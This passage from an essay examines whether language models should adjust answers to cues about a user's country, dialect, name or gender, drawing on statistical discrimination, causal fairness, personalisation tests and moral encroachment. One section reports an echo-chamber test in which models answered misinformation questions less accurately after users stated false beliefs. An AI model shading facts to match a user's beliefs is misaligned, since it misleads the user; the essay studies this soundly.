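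The emergency number and football examples depend on facts about the user that are easy to state. Economists have applied the same approach to a harder case, in which an employer must judge how good a worker is. They call it *statistical discrimination* to treat individuals differently because their group predicts something relevant, without any dislike of the group. Edmund Phelps published one of the first models of it in 1972. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) set out the model's equations and criticised its assumptions.

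The employer wants to know a worker's true skill, q, but sees only a test score, y. The score equals the true skill plus a random error. The employer's best estimate of the skill is

estimate = (1 − γ) × group mean + γ × score

The weight γ is the reliability of the test, which is the variance of true skill within the group divided by the variance of the scores. It lies between 0 and 1. If skill and error are both normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives this same weighted average, with the group mean as the base rate and the score as the evidence about the individual.

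Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one group has a mean skill of 60 and another 50. In both groups, true skill has a standard deviation of 10, and so does the test's error. The test's reliability is then 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5. Two applicants, one from each group, score 70. The employer estimates the skill of the applicant from the group with the higher mean at 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 70 = 65, and the other applicant's at 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60.

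A better test would narrow the gap. If the standard deviation of its error were 5, the reliability, γ, would be 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8, and the estimates would be 68 and 66. With a perfect test, both would be 70, and group membership would have no effect. In general, the gap between the estimates for two people with the same score, one from each group, is (1 − γ) times the gap between the group means. A model that rates job applicants and follows this formula should therefore give less weight to a name as it gets more information about the applicant's own record.

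A person's group can matter even if the group means are equal. Suppose both means are 50, but the test's reliability is 0.8 in one group and 0.5 in the other. A score of 70 then leads to estimates of 66 and 60 respectively, and a score of 30 leads to estimates of 34 and 40. The less reliable test hurts able people and helps weak ones. Phelps had assumed that tests were more reliable for Black workers than for white workers. Aigner and Cain thought this implausible, because a major American college-entrance test had predicted college grades less reliably for Black students.

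If a language model is worse at judging the quality of essays in African American Vernacular English, then under the formula it should move its estimate of a strong essay in that dialect further towards the average. That would be rational given how badly the model reads the dialect, but the writer's work would be underrated because of the model's weakness. It would be better for the model to learn to judge such essays accurately.

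Whether the employer in Phelps's model discriminates depends on how one defines discrimination. Aigner and Cain say that employers discriminate against a group when its average pay is out of proportion to its average productivity. By this definition the employer does not discriminate, since the estimates are right on average for each group. But the estimates can still be wrong for individuals. With the less accurate test in the first example, applicants whose true skill is 70 get an average estimate of 65 if they come from the higher group and 60 if they come from the lower one. Aigner and Cain accept that such errors are inevitable when employers have imperfect information.

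Aigner and Cain also doubt that employers would go on using the wrong group averages, because employers can see how well workers perform after hiring them, and competitors who judge more accurately will do better business. This argument is weaker for a chatbot, which may never get feedback on whether its guess about a user was correct, since the user may not know that it guessed. Even for employers, they concluded that statistical theories probably do not explain most discrimination in the labour market. Phelps's formula describes what an accurate and indifferent employer would do, so a model's treating two names differently is not evidence that it follows the formula.

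Schurz thinks that the principle of total evidence does not really conflict with rules against discrimination. On this view, once an employer knows the properties that directly affect how well applicants will do the job, their sex, race and age add no information about their performance. In Phelps's model, this is fully true only if the employer can measure those properties without error. With an ordinary test or CV, group membership still provides a little evidence, and an employer who followed the principle strictly would have to use it.

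The applicant also differs from the person who needs an ambulance, who supplies the cue and benefits if the model guesses well. The applicant supplies the cue too, but the employer gets most of the benefit of a better guess, and an applicant from the lower group loses by it. Good's theorem guarantees an improvement only by the standards of whoever is choosing. Some philosophers also think that even an accurate inference can wrong the person it concerns.

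### What listeners do with an accent

Defenders of using cues can also point out that people understand each other this way. Wu and Cai (2024), in *Speaker effects in language comprehension*, review research on how a speaker's identity affects what listeners understand. Listeners are surprised to hear a man say that he cannot sleep without his teddy bear, but not to hear the same from a little girl. Wu and Cai propose that listeners begin with broad expectations based on the speaker's age, sex or region, and replace them with more exact ones as the speaker continues. This resembles Phelps's formula, in which better evidence about the individual reduces the weight given to the group.

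Cai, Gilbert and colleagues (2017) tested whether listeners use a speaker's accent to interpret words that usually mean different things in Britain and America, in *Accent modulates access to word meaning*. "Bonnet", for example, more often means part of a car in Britain and a hat in America. In the first experiment, 57 British and 63 American participants heard 22 such words, all in a British accent or all in an American one, and typed the first thing that came to mind. The British participants were more likely to think of the American meaning when they heard an American accent. The American participants showed no reliable effect, perhaps because they had too little experience of British English to have learned what the accent indicates. Only 8% of them encountered British English every day, while 63% of the British participants encountered American English that often.

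The British result has the same two explanations as a model's answer to the football question. Listeners might infer that the speaker is American and then choose the meaning that Americans prefer. Or they might associate their memory of "bonnet" in an American accent directly with hats, without thinking about the speaker.

To separate these explanations, Cai and colleagues blended British and American recordings until half of the test words had no clear accent. They mixed these neutral words with clearly accented ones and told 73 British listeners that the speaker was a woman called Sarah. The listeners chose the American meaning of the neutral words more often when the surrounding words sounded American. The neutral recordings were identical in both conditions, so the sound of the individual word cannot explain the difference. A third experiment mixed written words with the spoken ones.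 The accent affected how listeners interpreted the spoken words but had no reliable effect on the written words, so the listeners were not simply thinking about America. They seem to have formed a view of the speaker and applied it to that speaker's words.

One could adapt this design for a language model by keeping the final question the same and changing the spelling only in earlier text. Suppose British spelling changed the answer when it appeared in the user's own messages, but not when it appeared in an article the user had pasted. The answer would then seem to depend on who wrote the text. An estimate of the user's country would explain this better than a loose association between British spelling and black and white footballs.

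The accent had only a small effect on human listeners. In the experiment with blended recordings, they chose the American meaning for 33% of the words in the American context and 28% in the British context. Their own dialect mattered far more. In the first experiment, Americans chose American meanings 78% of the time and Britons 28%. The small effect of accent does not necessarily mean that listeners gave it too little weight, because Cai and colleagues asked for the first thing that came to mind. Someone who knows that Sarah would mean a hat may still think of a car.

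Early chatbots produced a similar pattern. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, gave 36 of these words to a December 2022 version of ChatGPT and to Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. ChatGPT chose the American meaning 46% of the time for a user who claimed to speak American English and 36% of the time for one who claimed to speak British English. For Vicuna, the figures were 62% and 33%. But the users stated their dialect and country, so the experiment did not test whether either model could infer them from a cue. It also did not show that the models represented the user as American or British. The researchers suggest that the words "New York" earlier in a conversation could make the hat meaning of "bonnet" more likely. Both models are also old, so the results are mainly of historical interest and are weak evidence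 about current models.

Some linguists explicitly describe what listeners do as Bayesian inference. *Sociolinguistic Perception as Inference Under Uncertainty* (2018) proposes that listeners use the same knowledge of how speech varies between groups both to work out what someone said and to guess who is speaking. A simple model of an ideal listener, using measurements of real speech, shows that a listener could infer some aspects of a speaker's identity this way, but it does not establish that people carry out the calculation.

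In *How informative is dialect about vowel distributions?*, Kleinschmidt, Weatherholtz and Jaeger analysed recordings of vowels by 48 speakers, eight from each of six American dialect regions. They measured how much a speaker's dialect reveals about how they pronounce each vowel and, separately, how much it would help an ideal listener recognise the vowel. Dialect was informative even when the listener already knew the speaker's gender. Knowing the individual speaker improved recognition most. Knowing the dialect helped nearly as much as knowing the gender for some vowels, but helped little or not at all for others, because the listener would have identified them correctly anyway.

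### Belief and action

A cue can therefore change what someone should believe without changing what they should do. One objection to the evidential view is that Bayes' rule governs belief, while a response is an action, so even if a model should be 77% sure that the user is in the UK, nothing follows about what it should write.

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey distinguishes two meanings of "Bayes's rule": a rule for changing probabilities in the light of new evidence, and a rule from decision theory for choosing the act with the highest expected utility. He calls himself a Bayesian in the second sense only. The objector is right that the rule for probabilities is not enough to choose an answer, since the same 77% led to a direct answer about the football and a hedged one about the ambulance. Good's theorem avoids the objection because it is about choices, but it requires utilities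 as well as probabilities, and the evidence does not supply the utilities.

This makes it harder to judge a model by comparing its responses. Near a threshold, a small change in belief can produce a large change in the response. If the threshold is 90%, evidence that raises a probability from 89% to 91% leads the model to leave out the second emergency number. Elsewhere a large change in belief may have no visible effect, as when a wrong number is so dangerous that everyone should get both. A tester who wants to know whether a model has overreacted to a cue therefore needs either its probabilities or some idea of how bad each possible mistake would be.

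Someone also has to decide whose interests count. A company may care more than its users do about keeping answers short, and so set a lower threshold for answering directly. Two people can agree about every probability in the emergency example and still disagree about whether to give both numbers, because they weigh the possible outcomes differently. The evidential view identifies the source of this disagreement but does not resolve it.

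A supporter might also count moral objections as losses, but this gives up one of the conditions of Good's theorem. If judging someone by a cue is bad in itself, the utility of a response depends on how the model reached it as well as on the facts about the user. In the emergency example, using the wording reduces the average loss by 0.52 per message. If judging people by their wording added more than 0.52 to the loss per message, the model would do better to ignore the wording.

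## The case for using the cue only through a feature that matters to the answer

The third position holds that a cue may affect a response only through a feature that matters to the answer. British wording may lead a chatbot to give 999 as the emergency number, because the wording indicates the user's country and the right number depends on the country. The same wording should not make the chatbot less patient, because nothing it indicates would justify that. A supporter of invariance would object to both effects, while a supporter of the evidential view would accept either one if it made responses better on average, regardless of how the wording produced it.

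Most of the tools for this position come from research on causal fairness, especially attempts to relax counterfactual fairness. That standard rules out every effect of race or sex on a decision, however it arises.

### University admissions

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and about 35% of the women. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) found that the gap disappeared among applicants to the same department. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants.

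Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, use this case to introduce the *resolving variable*, a variable that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. If we accept that men and women may prefer different subjects, department choice is a resolving variable. The causal diagram then has two paths from sex to the decision:

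sex → department → decision

sex → decision

The path through the department is acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues call the other path *unresolved discrimination*, an effect of the attribute that reaches the decision without passing through any resolving variable.

They use "proxy" for the opposite kind of variable, one that the attribute influences and that should not affect the decision. A first name on an application form is an obvious candidate. (An informative proxy, in the sense used so far, only has to change a probability, whereas calling something a proxy in their sense already condemns its use.) A decision R is free of proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′ of the proxy P,

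P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

Here do(P = p) means that someone sets the proxy to p rather than observing that it equals p. Replacing "John" with "Joan" on a form is such an intervention, and it is much easier to specify than changing an applicant's sex. This is the same invariance requirement as before, but applied only to variables that someone has marked as proxies.

A calculation shows how much difference the marking makes. Suppose 80% of the women who apply to a university choose history and 20% choose engineering, while 30% of the men choose history and 70% choose engineering. History admits 30% of its male applicants and engineering admits 60%. Each department's admission rate for women is 5 percentage points lower than its rate for equally qualified men. Overall, the university admits 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 51% of the men and 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 55% = 31% of the women.

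If the committees treated every woman as they treat men, but women went on applying to the same departments, the university would admit 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36% of women. So 5 points of the 20-point gap come from the committees' treatment of women and the other 15 from the choice of department. *Path-specific* fairness rules out only the 5 points, while full counterfactual fairness rules out all 20, since a woman who applied to history might have applied to engineering had she been a man.

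This approach has two main versions. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, limit the average effect along the forbidden paths. They look for the probabilities that fit the data as closely as possible while keeping that average within a small range. Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, applies the idea to one person at a time. A decision about an applicant is fair if it matches the decision she would have received if her sex had been different along the unfair paths only. In the example, a woman who applied to history should have had a 30% chance of admission. Chiappa's version is stricter, because the average effect could be zero even if a department favours some women and rejects others.

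The causal diagram can't be inferred from the data alone. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after someone has chosen the resolving variables, no test based only on the observed statistics can determine in general whether a predictor discriminates through some other path, because two diagrams can produce the same statistics and lead to opposite verdicts.

### When the path runs through a guess

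For the football question the corresponding path is

spelling → estimated country → answer

This resembles the path through the department, except that the model has to guess the middle step, the user's country. An applicant chooses a department and writes it on the form, so the committee rarely gets it wrong. A chatbot user hasn't told the model her country and may not know that the model has estimated it.

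A model can therefore use a cue through a legitimate feature and still give the wrong answer. In the British schools, a model that answers "brown" to the American spelling is relying on the pupil's country, which the right answer does depend on, but it ignores the base rate. Causal fairness doesn't rule out this mistake without an added requirement that the estimate be accurate, and a defender of the third position has to take that requirement from the evidential view.

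A single estimate can also have both proper and improper uses. Suppose a user asks which phone to buy, and the model infers from her English that she lives in Lagos. Quoting prices in naira is sensible. If the model also recommends only the cheapest phones, it has used the same estimate to guess how much she can afford, and she may reasonably object. No list of legitimate features can therefore cover all purposes, because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the request and on the part of the answer it affects.

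Someone studying the Berkeley figures can hold the department fixed by comparing men and women who applied to the same one. Nobody can hold a model's estimate of the country fixed in the same way, although a tester can state the country in the prompt and check whether the cue still has an effect. Sometimes a tester can instead compare cues that suggest the same country. Suppose a software engineer asks a chatbot what salary to request. The average answer is $100,000 when the message is signed "John", €60,000 when it is signed "Seán" and €57,000 when it is signed "Siobhán". Both Irish names suggest Ireland about equally strongly, so an estimate of the country could explain the euros and most of the reduction, but not the €3,000 difference between Seán and Siobhán.

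That remaining difference might still reflect a real pattern in pay. If women in the same job earn less on average, a model asked to predict what someone earns would be more accurate if it used the name. But the model may use the name only if the right answer depends on the feature the name indicates and the model is entitled to use that feature. A woman who asks what salary to request presumably wants to know what the work is worth, so it's doubtful that her gender meets even the first condition. Someone who thought the right answer did depend on her gender, because employers respond differently to women who negotiate, would still have to argue that the model should pass that disadvantage on to her.

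### How Jin and colleagues test for implicit personalisation

Jin and colleagues (2024) made the most explicit attempt to apply this causal reasoning to language models. In their diagram the user's text affects the model's grasp of what the question means, S, and its estimate of the user's background, B. Both S and B affect the answer, Y. The model personalises its answer if there are two backgrounds, b₀ and b₁, for which

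P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

In words, the model must answer differently when someone sets its estimate of the user's background to different values.

Nobody knows where in the model to find B, so Jin and colleagues use a method they call *indirect intervention*. They create a large set of counterfactual pairs by taking questions written in the style of one background, such as American, and rewriting them in the style of another while trying to preserve the meaning.

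The test depends on the kind of answer. For answers with a numerical score, the null hypothesis is that the average difference between the two versions is zero. If that were true, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so Jin and colleagues flip the signs at random many times and count how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. For free text, they use a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the null hypothesis is that the median similarity is at or above a chosen threshold. They count the pairs above and below it, as one might check a coin for bias. Comparing three backgrounds means testing three pairs of backgrounds, so they divide the usual significance level of 0.05 by three to get about 0.017.

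The problem is that the diagram assumes a text contains nothing relevant except its meaning and the background it suggests. If a rewrite preserves the meaning, any change in the answer must then come through the estimate of the background. But a model could also associate "color" directly with brown footballs. The diagram has no arrow for that association, so the test counts any effect of style as personalisation.

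Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may infer a different background from the one the tester intended, and they argue that this would only make them underestimate the effect. That is right if style affects the answer only through the background the model infers, but if style also has a direct effect, the test overestimates personalisation. Later research relies less on a single causal diagram. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP-Dialog*, propose five for how a model might reason when it personalises.

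A positive result is also silent on whether the personalisation is good. To judge that, Jin and colleagues suggest a question from each of three traditions in moral philosophy:

- *Consequentialism:* Does the personalised response do more good than the ordinary one, for whom, and over what period?
- *Deontology:* Does using this feature for this purpose break a law or regulation, such as a rule on privacy or discrimination?
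- *Contractualism:* Would people accept the practice after a wide discussion, and do users know about it and consent to it?

They give no rule for resolving conflicts between the answers. The deontological question is also narrower than its name suggests, because most deontologists think an act can wrong someone without breaking any law. Even so, the questions cover matters that a causal diagram leaves out. In an appendix, Jin and colleagues add that if a system stores the inferred background, its designers must consider who might use it later. A user might welcome the model's guess about her country for one question about football but object to a permanent record of it.

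What a developer should do depends on both results. If a model personalises when it shouldn't, Jin and colleagues suggest rewriting prompts into a standard style before the model receives them, or removing the model's ability to infer the user's background. Either remedy would make the model respond the same way whatever the cue, which would also remove any good uses of the cue unless the developer applied the remedy only to certain kinds of request.

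### Three case studies from 2024

Jin and colleagues tested the method in three settings, using GPT-4 and several smaller models. The models all date from 2023, so the results are of historical interest, but the problems with the tests could recur with any model.

The researchers chose cultural adaptation as a case where personalisation is welcome. They collected 825 opinion questions from an existing survey dataset, such as whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, and used GPT-4 to generate 825 factual ones, such as what the national flag is. GPT-4 then worked American or British words into each of the 1,650 questions, using 203 pairs such as "metro" and "tube", and the researchers swapped each word for its counterpart to make the other version. The average similarity between the answers to the two versions was between 0.83 and 0.85 for all seven models, and every result was highly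 significant.

Jin and colleagues write that GPT-4 adapted most, with the largest average difference between its answers. But the figure they report for it is a *similarity* of 0.85, tied with Alpaca, a small open model, for the highest of the seven, so GPT-4's answers were among those that changed least. The claim is still in the version they posted on 31 October 2024. The main text describes a measure of difference while the appendix describes one of similarity, so they may have reversed the scale and forgotten to update the sentence.

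GPT-4 had the lowest similarity of any model on the opinion questions (0.83, though only by 0.01) and the highest on the factual questions (0.88). If the differences between models are real, GPT-4 adapted most where the case for adapting is weakest. A Briton who asks about the national flag almost certainly wants the Union Jack, but may not want the average British opinion when asking whether drinking is acceptable.

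The similarities may not indicate any adaptation, because a chatbot's answers also vary between runs. If two runs on an identical question typically had a similarity of 0.86, and the American and British versions had a similarity of 0.85, the spelling would have lowered the similarity by only 0.01. The threshold in the test should be the similarity between repeated runs, but Jin and colleagues give no value for their threshold and report no repeated runs. With 1,650 pairs, a threshold that is slightly too high would produce a tiny p-value even if the spelling had no effect. The score also doesn't show whether the American version received the American answer and the British version the British one.

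The second case study was essay writing, where Jin and colleagues consider personalisation harmful. They took 518 essay prompts from the GRE and TOEFL, two standard tests for university applicants, and had GPT-4 rewrite them in African American English and in the English of second-language speakers. For the second-language versions, they told GPT-4 to introduce more than two typical errors. Each model wrote a 300- to 350-word essay for every version, and an automatic scorer rated the essays.

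Jin and colleagues report that only Alpaca wrote essays of different quality for different varieties of English, but by their own rule five other models did too. Under that rule, a model fails if any of its three comparisons has a p-value below 0.017. GPT-4, Alpaca, both Vicuna models and two of the three Llama 2 models fail, and only the smallest Llama 2 passes. For example, GPT-4's essays for the standard and African American prompts differed by 0.25 points with a p-value below 0.005. The October 2024 revision has the same mismatch, so the study's data do not support the claim that most models treated the dialects equally.

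The figures do not clearly support the opposite conclusion either. By the formula that Jin and colleagues give for this case, a positive difference means that the African American prompts produced better essays than the standard ones. The difference was +0.79 for Alpaca and +0.25 for GPT-4, but between −0.24 and −0.30 for the two Vicuna models and the middle-sized Llama 2. Elsewhere in the paper the subtraction is reversed, so even the direction of these differences is uncertain. The rewritten prompts were also 17% longer on average and had nearly twice as many punctuation marks, so dialect was not the only thing that changed.

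The last case study was the echo-chamber test. The user states a belief, such as that the earth is round or that it is flat, then asks an unrelated factual question, such as whether vaccination causes autism. The questions came from a set of 1,952 about misinformation. GPT-4's accuracy was 88.7% when the user's stated belief was true and about 7 points lower when it was false. Accuracy fell by 7.7 to 9.5 points for the Llama 2 and Vicuna models, and by only 2.6 points for Alpaca, which was right less than 25% of the time to begin with. The prompts with false beliefs were about ten words longer on average, which may have contributed to the drop.

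Jin and colleagues treat this as a mixed case, because a false answer may please the user now and do harm later. The case is simpler under the third position. A user's belief in a flat earth does indicate something about them, perhaps that they also doubt vaccines. But whether vaccines cause autism does not depend on who is asking, so the belief is not a legitimate feature for that part of the answer. It could be legitimate for the explanation, since someone who distrusts vaccines may want to know more about how researchers tested them.

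### Who decides which features are legitimate

Bickel and colleagues thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women applying to Berkeley towards crowded and poorly funded fields. If so, one could object even to the accepted path through department choice, though the admissions committees might not be to blame for it. People who hold the university responsible only for how it treats applications will accept all 15 points in the earlier example, but those who think it should offset what happens to girls at school will not, and the admissions data can't settle which view is right.

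A chatbot's developer usually decides how it treats such cues, within any legal limits. The user could often decide for herself, by telling the model to use British English or to ignore her accent, but only if she knows that it is drawing conclusions from how she writes.

Some of these decisions depend mostly on facts. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of test for bias. The answers to *descriptive* tests depend on facts about the world, such as whether the compulsory draft in the United States applies to women. *Normative* tests presuppose a value. One earlier test, for instance, counts it as discrimination if a model's willingness to approve someone's loan, or to recommend going on a date with them, changes with that person's gender. *Correlation* tests record associations without specifying the right output, as when a model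 completes "The woman worked as". The completions could describe the jobs women have or the jobs they ought to be able to have, and a difference between the completions for men and women would mean something different in each case.

The distinction between descriptive and normative questions corresponds roughly to the two conditions on a legitimate feature. Whether the emergency number depends on the country is a descriptive question that anyone can look up, while whether a model may let someone's gender affect its career advice is a normative one. Many tests that swap a cue are correlation tests. Tests that compare lists of recommended films are an example, because nobody has said which films the user should get. Such tests can detect a difference but give no standard for judging it.

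Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and concluded that 32 of them count any difference between groups as a fault. A model that ignored group membership would get a perfect score on those 32. So they built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. To answer correctly, a model must distinguish between groups in half of the questions and treat them alike in the other half.

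The four descriptive benchmarks cover the religions of different countries, which groups are overrepresented in various jobs, when American law permits different treatment, and which religious groups have the better claim to asylum. In one legal question, a clothing shop bans staff from wearing headwear, and the model must say whether the shop could forbid a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The correct answer is the cap, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. The normative benchmarks cover which of two assumptions is more harmful, which of two offensive remarks is worse, whether a profession should do more to recruit a particular group, and who should avoid wearing an item with cultural significance.

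The first score, *difference awareness*, is the share of correct answers to the questions on which groups should be treated differently. The second, *contextual awareness*, is the number of those correct answers divided by that same number plus the number of cases in which the model wrongly favoured a group when it should have treated both alike. A model that always picked a group, and picked the right one whenever there was one, would score 100% on difference awareness but only 50% on contextual awareness.

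Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that neither greater general ability nor the usual methods of reducing bias solved the problem. Instructing a model to avoid bias could make it deny real differences. These questions test whether a model can tell when a feature matters, which the third position would require. They don't test whether it infers the feature from a cue, because they name the groups outright.

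### Whether models lack the judgement or skip it

Zhang, Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026). They suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but replace the hard question of whether a difference matters in a given case with the easy rule of treating everyone the same. Psychologists have described people making similar substitutions.

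Their remedy splits the task into two stages. The model first outputs one word indicating whether group membership is relevant to the question, then answers the question. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with four one-stage methods, including asking the question directly, on the four normative benchmarks. They left out the descriptive benchmarks because a model could fail those for lack of factual knowledge. The comparison covered ten models, from small open models to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The two-stage method had the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

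But difference awareness goes up whenever a model favours groups more often, whether or not it should, so it has to be read together with accuracy on all the questions. The averages below cover the ten models and are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures.

| Benchmark | Difference awareness: direct | Difference awareness: two-stage | Overall accuracy: direct | Overall accuracy: two-stage |
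|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% |
| Offensive remarks | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% |
| Recruitment of groups | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% |
| Cultural items | 43% | 54% | 65% | 64% |

On recruitment, the method raised difference awareness by 28 points but did not improve accuracy. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, correctly said that neither group needed extra help in about 44% of the cases where that was the right answer when it answered directly, but in about 14% when it used two stages. In the first stage, it judged group membership relevant in 97% of the recruitment questions, although it was relevant in only half. Zhang and colleagues report that this sort of imbalance was common and conclude that the shortcut has moved from the second stage to the first.

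They also replaced the model's first answer with the correct one, or with its opposite. On recruitment, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy was 86% with the correct first answer and 27% with the wrong one, so the model could act on a sound judgement of relevance when given one. On the offensive remarks, its accuracy was about 69% and 68% respectively. The method therefore improved accuracy on the benchmarks where the first answer made little difference, but not where it mattered. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models could already make the right distinction and only needed to be asked for it separately.

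The evidence for a rule of equal treatment is also mixed. On the recruitment questions, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 fits the hypothesis well. When asked directly, it treated the groups alike in more than 98% of the cases where it should have, but identified the group that needed help in only 12% of the others. Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-7B did nearly the reverse, identifying the right group 87% of the time but treating the groups alike in only about 15% of the cases that called for it.

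Zhang and colleagues also looked for the rule inside seven of the smaller models. They gave each model the same question with one label or the other, found the neurons whose activity changed most, and switched them off. Performance fell much further than when they switched off random neurons, which is evidence that the neurons affect the answers. The neurons associated with equal treatment were fewer and more often active together. In six of the seven models, they were also the more active set in over 70% of the questions when the question had no label. But only the label differed between the two conditions, so the neurons might be responding to the word and not to a principle of fairness.

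A developer who adopts the third position therefore can't yet rely on the model to judge which features are legitimate. Some models ignore differences that matter. Others treat irrelevant differences as important, and a prompt can make the first kind of model do this too. Someone would have to make the judgement in advance, at least for requests where mistakes are serious.

### The judgement behind the diagram

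The main objection to the causal method is that it assumes an answer to the moral question it appears to address, and so gives existing opinions an appearance of rigour. Two people who disagree about whether career advice should depend on gender will mark different paths in the causal diagram as acceptable. They can then run the same test on the same model and reach opposite verdicts, even if both calculate correctly.

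Much of this is true, but the other positions depend on similar judgements. A supporter of invariance has to choose which cues a model must ignore, and a supporter of the evidential view has to decide how bad each mistake would be. Defenders of the causal method can also argue that it makes people state their judgement in a form that others can test. Suppose a developer defends the lower salary for "Siobhán" by saying that the name indicates Ireland. The model should then give the same figure for "Seán", and a tester can check whether it does. If the figures differ, the defence fails, and the developer must either fix the model or say openly that gender is a legitimate feature in salary advice.

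The method works less well when the feature is vague. A developer who said that a dialect indicates the user's "communication preferences" could defend nearly any change in a response, from shorter sentences to simpler arguments, and no comparison of names or dialects would count against the claim. The claim can be refuted only if the feature is specific enough for a tester to find out whether a given user has it, and if the developer names it before seeing the results.

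## The objection that an accurate group inference can still wrong someone

According to the fourth position, a model's inference can wrong the person it concerns even if the developer has named a specific feature, shown that the cue indicates it and checked that the model gives the cue the right weight. Philosophers who discuss this view often start with something that happened to the American historian John Hope Franklin in 1995.

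Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington the night before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman there gave him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, points out that Franklin had been the club's first Black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black. The base rate therefore supported the woman's guess that he was an attendant.

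It is less clear that the rest of the woman's evidence supported her belief that Franklin was an attendant, because he was in a suit and the attendants wore uniforms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the club had 30 Black attendants for every Black member. The odds that a Black man there was an attendant would be 30 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If attendants were out of uniform 1% of the time and members never wore one, seeing the suit would cut the odds to 0.3 to 1, or about 23%. On these figures, the woman overlooked strong evidence about the man in front of her.

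But Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, notes that we can make the probability as high as we like by imagining more Black attendants. With 3,000 for every Black member, it would be 97% even after the woman had noticed the suit, and her order would be hardly less insulting.

### Who bears the mistakes

An inference from race that is right 97% of the time can still be wrong about every Black member of the club, because all its errors fall on them. If twenty guests reasoned as the woman did, all twenty would take Franklin for an attendant. If they instead relied on name badges and misread 3% of them at random, he could expect the mistake about once in 33 meetings. Bolinger argues that inferences from race concentrate errors in this way, and that insults which might be trivial on their own add up to a serious wrong.

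Good's theorem concerns the average result, so it doesn't answer this complaint. Franklin also couldn't prevent the inference through his own conduct, since he was already dressed as a member. The base rate was lopsided partly because the club had admitted so few Black members, so a guest who relied on that rate extended the effects of that exclusion.

### Moral encroachment

*Moral encroachment* is the view that the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence someone needs to be justified in holding it. In *Radical moral encroachment*, Basu (2019) argues that these stakes include the risk of wronging people through what we believe about them.

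Bolinger's version concerns *acceptance*, which means taking something for granted when deciding what to do. A person who accepts that Franklin is an attendant stops considering the possibility that he isn't. On Bolinger's account, she is entitled to do so only if her evidence justifies ignoring that possibility. One test is whether she would do the same thing if she were certain.

Suppose looking for someone in uniform causes the woman 1 unit of inconvenience, and ordering a member to fetch her coat does 50 units of harm. If she were certain that Franklin was an attendant, she should hand him the ticket. If she is only 97% confident, handing it to him does an expected 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 units of harm, which is more than 1, so she should look for a uniform. She therefore shouldn't take it for granted that he is an attendant.

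A supporter of the evidential view can accept this calculation, which is the same one that led a chatbot to give two emergency numbers. They would say the woman's belief was reasonable but she chose the wrong act. Bolinger thinks her reasoning was also faulty, because someone who has accepted a conclusion becomes less attentive to evidence against it, such as a suit.

Bolinger also denies that a higher probability is always enough. Suppose a bus injures someone, and the only evidence about which company is responsible is that one of them, whose buses are all blue, runs 90% of the buses in town. In another version, a company with blue buses and a company with green buses run equal numbers, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says the bus was blue. Bolinger thinks a court may hold the blue company liable in the second version but not in the first, even though the blue company is less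 likely to be responsible in the second. A natural explanation is that the witness would probably not have said the bus was blue if it had been green, while the blue company in the first version would have run 90% of the buses either way.

Most versions of moral encroachment raise the standard for outright belief but not for estimates of probability. The woman could then say that she never believed Franklin was an attendant and only thought it 97% likely. Sarah Moss's *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) answers this defence by arguing that estimates of probability can also amount to knowledge or fall short of it. According to Moss, we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a generalisation. Statistics about the group can't rule that out, so on her view the woman doesn't even know that Franklin is probably an attendant. Critics doubt that there is any such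 general duty, because doctors and insurers routinely rely on statistics about people and it isn't obvious that they should stop.

*Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* raises the different difficulty that high stakes can make some racial generalisations *easier* to justify. A doctor might do much more harm by wrongly dismissing a patient's inherited risk of a disease than by wrongly assuming it. If moral stakes set the standard of evidence, they should sometimes lower it, so moral encroachment doesn't support a general rule against inferences from race.

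### Whether a belief can wrong someone

*Doxastic wronging* is the stronger idea that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, whatever the believer does. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu imagines a waiter, Spencer, who cites studies showing that Black diners tip less on average than white diners. He believes that a Black diner in his section will tip worse than the white ones, and he says he bears no ill will. Basu argues that Spencer wrongs the diner by holding this belief, even if the evidence supports it.

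The studies support less than Spencer thinks. Suppose tips in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and the averages differ by half a standard deviation. A random member of the lower-tipping group would then tip less than a random member of the other group about 64% of the time. That might justify a slight expectation that the person at the table will tip less, but not an outright belief. Basu accepts that most people who claim to be like Spencer have false beliefs or hostile motives, but her argument requires only that someone with neither could exist.

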